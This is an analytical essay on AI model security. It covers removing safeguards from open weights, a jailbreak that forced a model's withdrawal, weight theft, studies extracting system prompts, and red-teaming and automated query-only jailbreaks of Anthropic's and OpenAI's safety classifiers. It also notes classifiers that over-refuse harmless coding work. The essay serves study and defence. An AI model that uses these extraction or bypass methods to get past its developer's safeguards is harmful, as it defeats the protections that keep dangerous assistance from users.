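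In 2025, Ann-Kathrin Dombrowski and colleagues at the research group FAR.AI compared Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models of many sizes with and without their safeguards. The gap in dangerous capabilities between the two versions grew with model size. How easily safeguards can be removed therefore matters more as open models improve.

OpenAI took this into account before it released its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025. Eric Wallace and colleagues at the company trained gpt-oss to be as dangerous as they could. They gave it web browsing and rewarded it for solving problems related to creating biological threats, and separately trained it on hacking exercises. The resulting model was still less capable than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" risk threshold in both areas. In biology it was perhaps slightly ahead of other open models.

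This is a sensible test for anyone about to publish weights, because it measures what the model can do after an attacker has removed every safeguard that can be removed. But it only covers what attackers can do at the time of the test. People can keep improving a released model for years with better training methods and tools, and the developer cannot recall it.

Several groups have tried to build refusals that survive fine-tuning, usually by training the model to resist simulated fine-tuning attacks. When Qi and colleagues re-tested two of these methods in late 2024, modest changes to the attacker's training settings often defeated them. Earlier defences for image classifiers had similarly worked mainly against the attacks their designers had in mind.

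Filtering the training data resists attacks better, because it leaves less for an attacker to uncover. Kyle O'Brien and colleagues tested this in 2025 by training 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. They removed documents about dangerous biology, using a list of key terms to flag them and a classifier to check the flagged ones. The filtering added less than 1% to the computing required, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. On a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology, the filtered models did little better than guessing.

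The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models what they had missed by fine-tuning them on text related to biological threats. The models withstood up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of this training, more than ten times as much as safeguards added after pretraining. This is a real improvement on a safeguard that lasts one minute, but an attacker with a good collection of documents and a moderate budget could probably go further, since 300 million tokens is less than a thousandth of the text these models were trained on.

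Even after filtering, the models could still use dangerous information if someone put it in the prompt or gave them a search tool. Filtering works best for knowledge that is rare and has few other uses. Hacking would be much harder to filter out, because a model that is good at writing and debugging code has already learned most of what it needs to find flaws in it.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5

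In June 2026, Anthropic had to withdraw a model three days after releasing it. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company released the model on June 9 in two versions, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to the partners in Project Glasswing, a small group of trusted organisations, for defensive security work.

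Amazon researchers then found a way to prompt Fable 5 that bypassed its safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. SiliconANGLE, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about the findings.

On Friday, June 12, the US government imposed export controls on both models. The order barred all foreign nationals from using them, including Anthropic's non-citizen staff (Tom's Hardware, *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls*). Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

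The two sides disagree about what happened just before the order. David Sacks, a White House adviser, said the administration had asked Amodei to fix or withdraw Fable 5, but he declined. A source familiar with Anthropic told Fortune that the company had 90 minutes to pull the model and had heard nothing earlier about a national security threat (*How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, 2026). Amodei reportedly argued in calls with officials that the bypass was narrow.

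Anthropic later tested how much the bypass had exposed. Less capable models, including its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could write the same exploit demonstration, even Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from the previous year. Anthropic had set its classifiers to block many probably harmless requests as a safety margin, and it says the Amazon technique got through only requests within that margin.

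These findings come from a company defending its own product, but Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security and had seen Amazon's report, shares its reading. She told Axios (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026) that the researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders normally ask. She thought the government's response was far out of proportion.

Anthropic nonetheless trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. That figure doesn't measure how well the classifier blocks other techniques. When it blocks a request, the user gets a notice and an answer from Opus 4.8 instead. The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, considered both extraordinarily strong.

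The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* points out that users had already complained that Fable 5 was too restrictive at its first release. *Fable's Return and Fallout* describes further complaints, within days of the model's return, that its performance had got worse.

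The government approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations on June 26 and lifted the controls on both models on June 30. Fable 5 came back on July 1, after 19 days.

Very little of this would have been possible if Anthropic had published the weights on June 9. People in many countries would have downloaded them by June 12, and the order could have made Anthropic take down its own copy but could not have removed theirs. Meta had this problem in 2023, when it shared the weights of its first LLaMA model with approved researchers and somebody posted them publicly about a week later. Meta sent takedown requests, but the copies kept circulating. Anthropic could also have published its new classifier, but people who intended to misuse the model would have had no reason to install it.

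The episode is better evidence that a developer can withdraw a closed model than that this one needed to be withdrawn. If Kimi K2.7 could do the same things, anyone who wanted those answers could have used it throughout the 19 days. Ordinary customers lost the most, and a government that knew about one narrow bypass had been able to cut all of them off in an evening.

### How well can developers guard the weights?

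The developer loses all this control if somebody steals the weights. A thief doesn't have to reconstruct anything from the model's replies, and can remove the safeguards as easily as if the developer had published the weights.

The usual yardstick for protection against theft comes from the RAND Corporation, a US research institute. Nevo, Karpur and colleagues identified 38 ways to attack weights in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), from bribing employees to breaking into data centres, and defined five levels of security by the kind of attacker a developer could probably keep out:

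| Level | Attacker | Approximate resources |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur | $1,000 and several days |
| 2 | Professional hacker | $10,000 and several weeks |
| 3 | Criminal syndicate or insider | Ten experts, $1 million, several months |
| 4 | Ordinary operation by a leading state agency | 100 people, $10 million, a year |
| 5 | Top-priority operation by one of the most capable states | 1,000 people, $1 billion, several years |

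On December 4, 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below level 3, citing two people familiar with the matter (summarised in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). Brianna Rosen, who used to work at the White House National Security Council and has examined both companies' security, told the newspaper that neither fully met level 3. The speaker in *Security*, an undated FAR.AI talk, guessed that most leading developers were finishing level 2 and moving into level 3.

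Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. That is a fair complaint about the exact rating, but Anthropic itself said in an August risk report that its current safeguards did not cover sophisticated insiders, or state attackers who combine several previously unknown software flaws. It added that no other leading developer met that standard either.

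Because model weights are large, developers can slow their theft by limiting how fast data leaves their network. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. A thief could copy it in a little over two hours over a connection of one gigabit per second. At one megabit per second, the same theft would take about three months, and somebody would have a good chance of noticing. Anthropic announced limits of this type in May 2025. The limits have to leave enough bandwidth for replies to customers, and they don't stop someone from carrying the weights out of the building on a disk.

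Developers are now giving up more to protect their weights. In November 2026, Anthropic told prospective shareholders that it had put off pretraining a new model for more than a month to strengthen its protection against weight theft, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a November 30 passage in which Amodei said that Anthropic had moved the start from November to January, a delay of six weeks or more, mainly to protect the weights better and improve the model's alignment. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. It could last longer if Anthropic isn't satisfied with its progress by January, Johnson (2026) reported in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*.

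Delaying training is a more reliable precaution than delaying release, since nobody can steal weights that don't exist yet. According to Deutscher (2026), in *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic's internal safety efforts*, Anthropic is replacing outside software with its own code to make its weights harder to steal, and Amodei wants auditors to test developers with simulated attacks. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) describes Anthropic's and OpenAI's efforts to hire people with espionage experience, including OpenAI's reported recruitment from the CIA.

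A company will not get from level 3 to level 5 in six weeks. RAND defines the attackers at the top level as able to work on a single target for years.

A theft would probably do less damage than a public release, at least at first. A government that stole a frontier model would have good reasons to keep it to itself, so criminals and terrorists wouldn't automatically get it too. But a theft might go undetected, and the developer would then keep acting as if its classifiers screened every use of the model.

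### How long before an open model catches up?

Even perfect security can't keep a capability scarce once somebody else publishes an equally good model. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines results from many benchmarks into a single scale. In October 2025, it estimated that open-weight models matched the best closed ones after about three months on average. In January 2026, a separate Epoch comparison found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. Both figures can be right because Meta and other Western companies also released strong open models in that period.

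Amodei estimated in November 2026 that American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. This is his judgement, not a measurement, and he wants the lead to look worth protecting. But his estimate overlaps with Epoch's range, and since the best open-weight models are now Chinese, it's a reasonable guide to how long a closed model's abilities take to become widely available.

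Benchmarks may understate the gap, because a developer that is catching up can concentrate on the skills they test. Kimi K2.7 matched Fable 5 on the tasks in Amazon's report, but much weaker models also matched Fable 5 on the one exploit, so those tasks were too easy to show how far apart the models were on hard ones.

The gap could also change. Distillation probably narrows it, and Anthropic reports in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) that new methods have cut the data distillers collect from Claude by around 90 to 99 percent. If that lasts, the companies that relied on this data may fall further behind. But criminals may not need the best model. Johnson (2026) describes in *AI's 'middle class' has gotten dramatically better at hacking* how researchers are increasingly concerned about cheaper and more efficient models, which more people can afford to run themselves.

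The protection ends at whichever comes first, a theft or an equally capable open model. If the chance of theft in any one year is $p$ and the gap is $g$ years, the chance that the weights stay secret for the whole gap is roughly

$$(1-p)^g$$

Nobody knows $p$, but suppose it is 20%. With a gap of nine months, the weights have an 85% chance of staying secret until an open model catches up. Reducing $p$ to 5% would raise this to 96%, which is a worthwhile improvement, but better security cannot make the protection last longer than nine months. It would last longer only if the developer stayed further ahead or other developers stopped publishing their weights.

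The value of a few months' delay depends on how defenders use it. Software companies can use a closed model to find and fix flaws in their products before an open model lets anyone search for them, which was the purpose of giving Mythos 5 to the Glasswing partners. The fixes help only if the people who run the software install them in time. Preparing for a new biological threat could mean developing vaccines and stockpiling equipment, and little of that could be done in nine months.

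Others want the lead so that they can slow down and work out how to keep much more capable systems under control. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. Because the American lead over China is far shorter than that, he argues, it would probably take an international agreement as well.

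### The case for releasing weights

Open weights have benefits that even generous access to a closed model cannot match. Researchers can look inside an open model, retrain it, and repeat each other's experiments without permission. Much of what people outside the companies know about attacks and defences comes from such work. For example, O'Brien and colleagues could not have tested data filtering with only chat access to a model.

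Defenders also benefit from open weights. A hospital's security team can run an open model on its own machines without sending confidential code to another company. It can also search for vulnerabilities without being blocked by a classifier that cannot distinguish defenders from attackers, and nobody else can restrict or withdraw its copy of the model. Moussouris argued in June that all AI models need to be able to help defenders with the sort of work in Amazon's report. Fable 5 became less useful for some of this work after the new classifier arrived, and for 19 days it wasn't available.

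The ability to withdraw a model also gives a lot of power to a few companies and to the government whose laws they have to follow. The June order was aimed at everyone who was not a US national. A business in Germany or India that depends on a closed American model has to consider that it might lose access on a Friday evening for reasons unrelated to the business.

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argued in 2024 that a model's release should be judged by how much risk it adds to what people can already do with existing tools, including web search and other models. Anthropic now reasons similarly about jailbreaks. The first criterion in its proposed severity scale is how far a jailbreak takes the user beyond what is already available.

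By that standard, there is little safety reason to withhold a model that is no better at anything dangerous than the models those people can already download. The case for keeping weights closed is strongest for a model that would give everyone a serious new ability to cause harm, because a developer can't reverse the release if it proves to be a mistake. The developer can still publish the weights later, once other open models have caught up. In August 2025, xAI released the weights of Grok 2.5, which it had already replaced with newer models.

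## Does keeping the system prompt secret make a model safer?

A system prompt is much harder to keep secret than a model's weights, because it is often only a few pages long and the model has to process all of it before every answer.

The model receives the system prompt, the user's message and any documents as a single stream of tokens. Labels mark where each part came from, but *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (Zoppi Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini, 2026) explains that these are only conventions the model learns to follow in training. An instruction never to reveal the prompt is therefore more text in the stream, competing with a user's request to reveal it.

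Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications*, examined this competition inside three small open models. For each token it writes, a model scores every earlier token and converts the scores into shares of its attention, using the same formula that turns logits into probabilities. A token that scores 2 higher than another gets about 7.4 times as much attention. When an extraction succeeded, the words of the attacker's request tended to score slightly higher than those of the protective instruction, and the conversion turned this small difference into a wide gap in attention from the first token of the reply. This is only a correlation, but a defence that pushed attention back towards the instruction did reduce leakage.

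Users can also infer instructions from the model's behaviour. If an airline's assistant has to offer a voucher before a refund, a customer who asks for several refunds will probably work that out.

### Extracting prompts from 41 models

In *Just Ask*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (January 2026) used an AI coding agent to extract system prompts from 41 commercial models. The agent had 28 conversational techniques and 20 attempts per model, and saw only the text of the replies. It favoured techniques that had worked on that model but kept trying others.

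It succeeded every time by the researchers' measure. The 12 closed models took an average of 4.8 turns of conversation, and the 23 open-weight models took 2.4. Six community fine-tunes of open models took 1.3.

The researchers did not have the true prompts for most of these models, so they judged success by how consistent the extracted texts were. They used another model to turn each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then measured how similar the lists were. The consistency score averages the agreement between repeated attempts with one technique and the agreement between different techniques. A score of 0.7 or higher counted as a success. OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex got 0.846 on the first measure and 0.809 on the second, for a score of 0.828.

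Without the true prompt for comparison, a high score does not show that an extracted text is accurate, because a model that invents the same plausible prompt every time would also score well. Zheng and colleagues reached the models through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many developers' programming interfaces. Customers who use these interfaces normally write their own system prompts, so some of the 41 models may have had no hidden prompt and just described how they usually behave.

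The results give some reason to suspect that some of the extracted prompts were not genuine. The researchers classed 68% of the extractions as weak because they contained little beyond the model's identity and general principles such as being helpful. Only Grok, from xAI, gave its prompt word for word. Eleven models named the wrong developer, which a genuine system prompt would be unlikely to do.

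Zheng and colleagues also checked their method against prompts they could obtain. Their extraction from Grok had a similarity of 0.89 to the prompt that xAI publishes. For part of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, they compared their extraction with a version someone had recovered from the software, and the similarity was 0.94. It was 0.87 for Google's Gemini CLI, whose code is public, but only 0.67 for OpenAI's Codex CLI. In tests with known prompts, the correlation between consistency and accuracy was 0.94. The method clearly recovers real prompts, but its perfect record on 41 models is weaker evidence than it looks.

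The evidence is firmer for ordinary products. Yang and colleagues sent already public extraction requests to 1,200 applications on six commercial platforms, including OpenAI's GPT Store. They counted a leak only if the application's developer confirmed it, or if at least seven of ten repeated attempts gave consistent text and two researchers agreed. By this standard, 1,064 applications (89%) leaked.

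### How much do defences help?

About 52% of the applications that leaked their system prompts had instructions not to reveal them. Such instructions often fail, but the study does not show whether they reduce leaks, because Yang and colleagues do not say how many of the applications that kept their prompts secret also had these instructions.

Zheng and colleagues tested defences against prompt extraction on four frontier models of the time, using system prompts that the researchers already knew. A plain instruction not to reveal the prompt reduced the similarity between the extracted and true texts by 6.0%. A longer defence that described the known attacks and how to respond to them reduced it by 18.4%. On Claude Opus 4.5, the plain instruction very slightly increased the similarity.

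Other studies found larger effects:

| Study | Model | Defence | What leaked | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | Four frontier models | Plain instruction | Similarity to the true prompt | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| | | Description of the attacks | Similarity to the true prompt | 0.72 | 0.59 |
| Li and colleagues | GPT-4o | Plain instruction | Similarity to the true prompt | 0.81 | 0.73 |
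| | | Plain instruction | Key terms recovered | 50% | 15% |
| Sahu and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Rewritten prompt | Prompts that leaked | 74% | 11% |
| | GPT-4.1 mini | Rewritten prompt | Prompts that leaked | 98% | 67% |
| | Llama 3 8B | Rewritten prompt | Prompts that leaked | 96% | 76% |

The GPT-4o results, from *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026), may explain why the plain instruction looked so weak in *Just Ask*. Overall similarity fell by only about a tenth, but the attacker recovered far fewer of the terms that made the prompt distinctive. Similarity scores can understate what a defence protects because two descriptions of an inventory assistant will resemble each other even if one lacks all the details. However, Li and colleagues did not adapt any of their attacks to the defence, and adaptive attacks had already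 broken several defences that relied on extra instructions.

Sahu, Samanta and Soosahabi (2026), in *Evaluation and Hardening of LLM System Instructions Against Extraction via Encoding Attacks*, started with 46 prompts that all their models had protected against direct questions. Most of the prompts leaked when the request was disguised as a different kind of task. The researchers then had a reasoning model rewrite the prompts with clearer, more explicit confidentiality rules, which helped a lot on some models but much less on Llama 3 8B. The models in the table from both studies are old or small, so the exact rates are weak evidence about current frontier models.

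More recently, Zoppi Serpa and colleagues put a random 16-character code in the system prompt of each of the 363 text models listed in OpenRouter's catalogue on October 6, 2026, and told each model never to reveal it. An AI agent with a human supervisor extracted the code from 296 of them. Another 17 were unavailable or could not take part, and the other 50 did not reveal it. Those 50 included Claude Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra, Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Near the end of the experiment, about 2,700 more conversations with the remaining models yielded only one more code.

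Slightly older models from the same companies, such as Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.5, revealed the code. The newest ones are evidently much better at following this kind of instruction, although a different attacker might still succeed. But a random code is unusually easy to protect, because the model can recognise it exactly and never needs it to answer a question. A rule about refunds, by contrast, has to affect what the assistant tells customers.

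Some defences work outside the prompt. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (Nayan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that checks each message and looks for suspicious relationships between messages in a session. Against two attacks that adapted to the model's responses, it cut exact leaks to 1% or less and leaks of fragments to between 1% and 9%. It wrongly flagged up to 3.4% of harmless traffic, which would annoy many customers of a busy service. The study did not consider attackers who spread their questions over several accounts.

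A platform that controls the model can go further by replacing the written prompt with learned numbers that have a similar effect. In Yang and colleagues' tests, this nearly eliminated leaks, but ordinary answers scored about 4 to 6 out of 10, compared with about 6 to 8 for defences that just added protective text to the prompt. Their own defence, which redirects attention, was about as secure as the learned numbers and a third more usable. A company renting a closed model through an ordinary interface couldn't install either defence itself.

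### What should go in a system prompt?

The harm from a leak depends mostly on what the prompt contains. Passwords, access keys and private data should not be there. Yang and colleagues found access secrets in 1.6% of the leaked prompts, or about 17 applications. One popular travel planner had a key for a mapping service in its prompt, so anyone who extracted the prompt could use the service on the developer's account. Another 2.9% contained developers' personal details, sometimes including home addresses.

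A key is easy to replace, but it is still a poor secret if an attacker can get it by asking the model. The travel planner's model didn't need access to the key. It could have requested a route from ordinary software, which could have added the key before contacting the mapping service.

Rules of behaviour have to be in the prompt, but they should work even when users know them. Suppose the airline lets its assistant approve refunds of up to $200. The booking system should reject anything larger, whatever the model writes. Otherwise a customer might talk the assistant into a $2,000 refund without ever seeing the rule. Zoppi Serpa and colleagues recall that in 2023 a Chevrolet dealer's chatbot accepted an offer of $1 for a new Tahoe after a customer told it to agree with anything customers said.

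The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a nonprofit that publishes widely used security guidance, takes the same view. Its *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* advises developers not to treat the prompt as a secret or a security control, and to keep credentials out of it. OWASP says the real risk comes from the sensitive data and misplaced controls behind the prompt, rather than from disclosure of its wording. Attackers can learn many of the prompt's rules by using the application.

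Developers can't enforce every rule in ordinary software such as a booking system. For example, no simple check can decide whether an answer about chemistry is dangerous, so developers have to rely on the model's training and on classifiers.

Prompts also contain commercial know-how, but a rival who copies an application such as a travel planner does not make the original less safe. Every prompt that Yang and colleagues recovered revealed enough about how the application worked to help someone reconstruct or copy it. This can be a serious loss for a small company whose product is mostly a good prompt on another company's model. Alibaba and Baidu both rated the leaks as medium-severity vulnerabilities.

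### Does a leaked prompt help a jailbreaker?

A leaked prompt could help an attacker get past a model's safeguards. Zheng and colleagues give the example of a prompt that allows more detailed answers in an educational context. An attacker who has read it knows to claim an educational purpose. In Yang and colleagues' sample, 0.8% of the leaked prompts contained internal rules for resisting jailbreaks and prompt injections.

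Li and colleagues tested whether extracted prompts help with a later attack. They tried to make GPT-4o abandon its task and print a harmless sentence. This worked 13.33% of the time without an extracted prompt and 76.67% of the time with the best one.

The leaked information cannot explain all of this apparently very large benefit, because the two attacks also used different wording. One of the weaker extraction methods recovered less than 1% of the true prompts' key terms, yet adding its reconstructions still raised the success rate to 40.67%. Much of the improvement therefore probably came from the new wording, or from including any text that looked like a system prompt. Accurate information may also have helped, since better extractions generally led to more successful attacks. A comparison with invented prompts in the same wording would have separated the two effects.

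Printing a harmless sentence is also very different from explaining how to make a weapon. None of these studies measured whether a leaked prompt helps people get harmful content from a model with strong safeguards.

The danger is easier to see with agents, which can open files or send messages, because their prompts often list the available tools. Yang and colleagues cite a reported flaw in the coding agent Windsurf that let attackers use what they learned from its prompt to abuse a poorly protected tool and obtain configuration files. Hiding the prompt might have delayed attackers, but the tool would still have needed fixing.

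Agents can also make extraction harder by showing users only their final actions. Li and colleagues found that five earlier extraction methods recovered few or none of the key terms from six such agents. Their own method recovered between 4% and 77%, depending on the agent.

### Companies that publish their prompts

Anthropic publishes system prompts for Claude. In the post proposing its jailbreak severity scale, the company said that getting Claude to reveal its prompt is not a cybersecurity risk and that it does not intend to prevent this. Consistent with this, Claude Code revealed 6,973 tokens of instructions at the first request in Zheng and colleagues' study.

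The published text includes safety rules. Software developer Simon Willison noticed that the prompt for Fable 5.1 had a new paragraph telling Claude not to help people make or distribute illegal drugs. Knowing this rule would hardly help a would-be drug maker, since one refused request would reveal it.

However, Willison points out that the prompt Anthropic publishes leaves out instructions for particular tools and features, such as web search and memory. Unofficial copies still circulate, and Breunig (2026), in *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt*, used one from a public collection of leaked prompts and compared versions to study Anthropic's product decisions.

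OpenAI's GPT models resisted system prompt extraction more than any others in *Just Ask*, while Grok described its instructions freely. This does not show that the GPT models were safer, because the companies also differ in how they train their models and what classifiers they use. A better test would measure how often jailbreaks succeed against the same model before and after its developer publishes the prompt. If the rate rose sharply, the developer would know that some of its safeguards had depended on the prompt staying secret.

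## Do secret safety classifiers hold up against attackers who can only query them?

A safety classifier is easier to keep secret than a system prompt, because it never writes anything to the user. An attacker sees only whether the system blocked a request. The best classifiers have held up fairly well against people working by hand, but less well against automated attacks that send hundreds of thousands of queries.

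Most of the public evidence comes from Constitutional Classifiers, which Anthropic built to stop people from using Claude to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

### From written rules to a classifier

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, start with a "constitution", a plain-English list of what the classifiers should allow and block. The list for chemical weapons, for example, allows explanations of high-school chemistry but blocks help with purifying restricted chemicals. Without the allowed categories, the classifiers would block far too many harmless questions.

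A language model that has not learned to refuse then writes many requests in every category and answers them. The researchers translate and paraphrase these examples, or rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks, so that the classifiers learn to recognise the content and not just particular wordings. They also add ordinary harmless requests. If a new threat appears, they can change the rules, generate new examples and retrain the classifiers.

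The first version had two classifiers. One read the user's input before the model answered. The other read the reply as the model wrote it, and after each token $t$ it estimated the probability $p_t$ that the finished reply would be harmful. The system cut off the reply as soon as this estimate passed a threshold $\tau$, so it blocked any reply for which

$$\max_t \, p_t > \tau$$

This lets users read an answer while the model is still writing it, but one classifier error anywhere in a long reply will stop it. If the classifier wrongly gives a high score to one token in 100,000, the system will cut off about 1% of harmless 1,000-token replies.

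Sharma and colleagues' prototype classifier was so cautious that it refused about 44% of the traffic on Anthropic's chat service. An improved version raised the refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. In automated tests, it blocked more than 95% of jailbreak attempts, while Claude without the classifier blocked 14%.

### Reading the request and the reply together

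Further testing showed that the output classifier could miss replies that were harmful only in the context of the user's request, because it did not see the request. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced the input and output classifiers with an exchange classifier, which checks the request first and then reads the reply alongside it. This made the system more robust but 50% more expensive.

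To reduce computing, the designers split the work into two stages. A small model checks every exchange and passes the suspicious ones, about 10%, to a larger model that decides whether to block them. A false alarm in the first stage uses some extra computing but does not affect the user, so the designers could make that stage very sensitive.

The final version uses a probe for the first stage. Like the bank's loan model, the probe is a logistic regression. Its inputs are the activations $h_t$, the numbers that Claude computes internally while it processes token $t$, and its score is

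$$z_t = w \cdot h_t + b$$

where $w$ and $b$ are learned. Claude has to compute the activations anyway, so the probe adds almost nothing to the cost. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a 27-billion-parameter open model would take about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would take about 8 billion.

A single odd token could still set off a probe that judged each one alone. During training, the researchers therefore average the score over 16 tokens:

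$$\bar{z}_t = \frac{1}{16}\sum_{k=0}^{15} z_{t-k}$$

Suppose 15 tokens score −4 and one scores +6. Judged alone, the odd token would mean a 99.8% probability of harm, but the average is about −3.4, which means 3%. (In use, the system keeps a running average that gives recent tokens more weight.)

The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a second classifier, which the researchers trained from Claude Haiku 4.5. For those exchanges, the system combines the two scores:

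$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\, z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\, z_{\text{classifier}}$$

In tests on past jailbreak attempts, a probe and a separate classifier together did better than either alone, apparently because they tend to make different mistakes.

### Thousands of hours of attempts

Anthropic paid outsiders to attack each version, a practice called red-teaming. For the prototype, it invited 405 people, 183 of whom took part actively, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak that would get Claude to answer ten forbidden questions. They spent between 3,200 and 7,400 hours on it. None of their 113 reports showed Claude answering all ten questions with even half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. But the prototype refused 44% of all requests, which should have made it hard to break.

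A public demonstration in February 2025 was a fairer test. According to Anthropic's post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 339 people spent a total of about 3,700 hours trying to get a protected model to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody got answers to all eight in the first five days. Four people did in the last two days, one with a universal jailbreak and another with a nearly universal one.

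The demonstration was in some ways easier than a real attack. An automated grader told participants whether each answer was detailed enough to count, but someone trying to build a weapon would have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas in normal use it could have updated them or investigated users who repeatedly triggered them.

For the 2026 systems, Cunningham and colleagues counted high-risk flaws, meaning attacks that answered more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model:

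| System | Running cost | Attempts | High-risk flaws | Requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 28% | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with a probe | 3.5% | 198,000 | 1 | 0.05% |

Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the last system, and nobody found a jailbreak that got all eight questions answered in the required detail. In a month-long trial on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, its refusal rate was 0.05%.

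The cost savings are certain, but the improvement in robustness is less so. If the last system had been as easy to break as the one before it, 198,000 attempts would have found 1.7 high-risk flaws on average, with a nearly even chance of finding at most one. If it had been as easy to break as the oldest system in the table, that chance would still have been about 12%. The campaigns also differed in their prizes and some of their questions.

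1,736 hours is only about a year's work for one person, or a little over a month's for a team of ten. Experts from outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks when they attacked the two-stage system without the probe, though they needed a lot of effort and automated tools.

When Anthropic published the first results, Willison objected to the emphasis on universal jailbreaks, since a jailbreak that answers only some of the questions also exposes a gap. Anthropic focuses on universal jailbreaks because an amateur trying to make a weapon needs detailed, correct answers about many steps and cannot tell which ones are wrong. The most successful person in the first programme got fully detailed answers to six of ten questions. If an attacker had a 60% chance of getting a fully detailed answer for each step of a ten-step process, the chance of getting all ten would be $0.6^{10}$, or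 0.6%.

That calculation probably underestimates attackers. It treats the steps as independent and allows one try at each, but a real attacker can rephrase a question or find a missing step in a textbook. It also assumes that attackers need help with every step, though a trained chemist would not.

### What Anthropic published

Much of the design of these secret classifiers is public. Sharma and colleagues printed full constitutions and the text they used to instruct the classifiers, and the red-teamers received a description of the system's architecture. Cunningham and colleagues published the training formulas, identified the models behind the classifiers and gave the values 0.55 and 0.45 used in the final score. However, Sharma and colleagues omitted "certain details to preserve system security", Anthropic has not released the trained classifiers, and users do not see the scores.

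This is close to what Kerckhoffs recommended. Much of the design is public, and the secret is a set of learned weights that the developer can replace by retraining. The published method would help an attacker train a similar classifier to practise on, but it would have different weights and make somewhat different mistakes. The probe would be even harder to copy, because its inputs are activations that only someone with Claude's weights can compute.

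A retrained classifier still has to learn the same rules, so it may share many of the old one's weaknesses if Anthropic generates the training examples in the same way.

The test results provide little evidence of how much the secrecy contributed. The red-teamers knew roughly how the system worked but had neither its weights nor its scores. To measure the effect of secrecy, Anthropic would have to give some attackers full access and compare how quickly attackers succeeded with and without it.

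### Successful attacks

In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reported an automated attack that relies only on whether the system flags each request. The attack found universal jailbreaks for Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers with about 660,000 queries ($330) and for OpenAI's GPT-5 input classifier with about 800,000 ($210). In 2025, researchers at FAR.AI found weaknesses in pipelines that combine several layers of safeguards.

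The institute's result shows that hiding a classifier's scores does not stop a determined attacker, just as it did not protect image classifiers from attacks that used only the final answer. The attack on Anthropic's classifiers took more than three times as many attempts as all the attacks on the probe-based system combined, but the queries cost very little, at a twentieth of a cent each.

The few hundred dollars don't include the months the institute spent developing the attack. Even with the institute's help, a researcher at a leading AI company needed several weeks to reproduce it. The accounts were also exempt from bans. An ordinary account would probably have been banned for so many flagged requests long before the attack finished.

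The institute withheld some details of the method and told both companies before publishing. Both have added defences against this particular attack, but the institute doubts that better classifiers alone will be enough, because its method is a general way of searching for jailbreaks. It recommends looking for suspicious patterns across many requests.

Safeguards have still become much harder to break. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), a member of the institute's team, reported that the team had broken every system it tested, but that the time required for some models had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours in six months. Differences in model capability accounted for less than 10% of the variation in resistance, so the progress probably came from developers' work on safeguards.

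### Why a weak filter has gaps even when it is secret

Some gaps would remain even if the developer kept the classifier perfectly secret. In *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026) proved this for filters that do much less computation than the model they guard.

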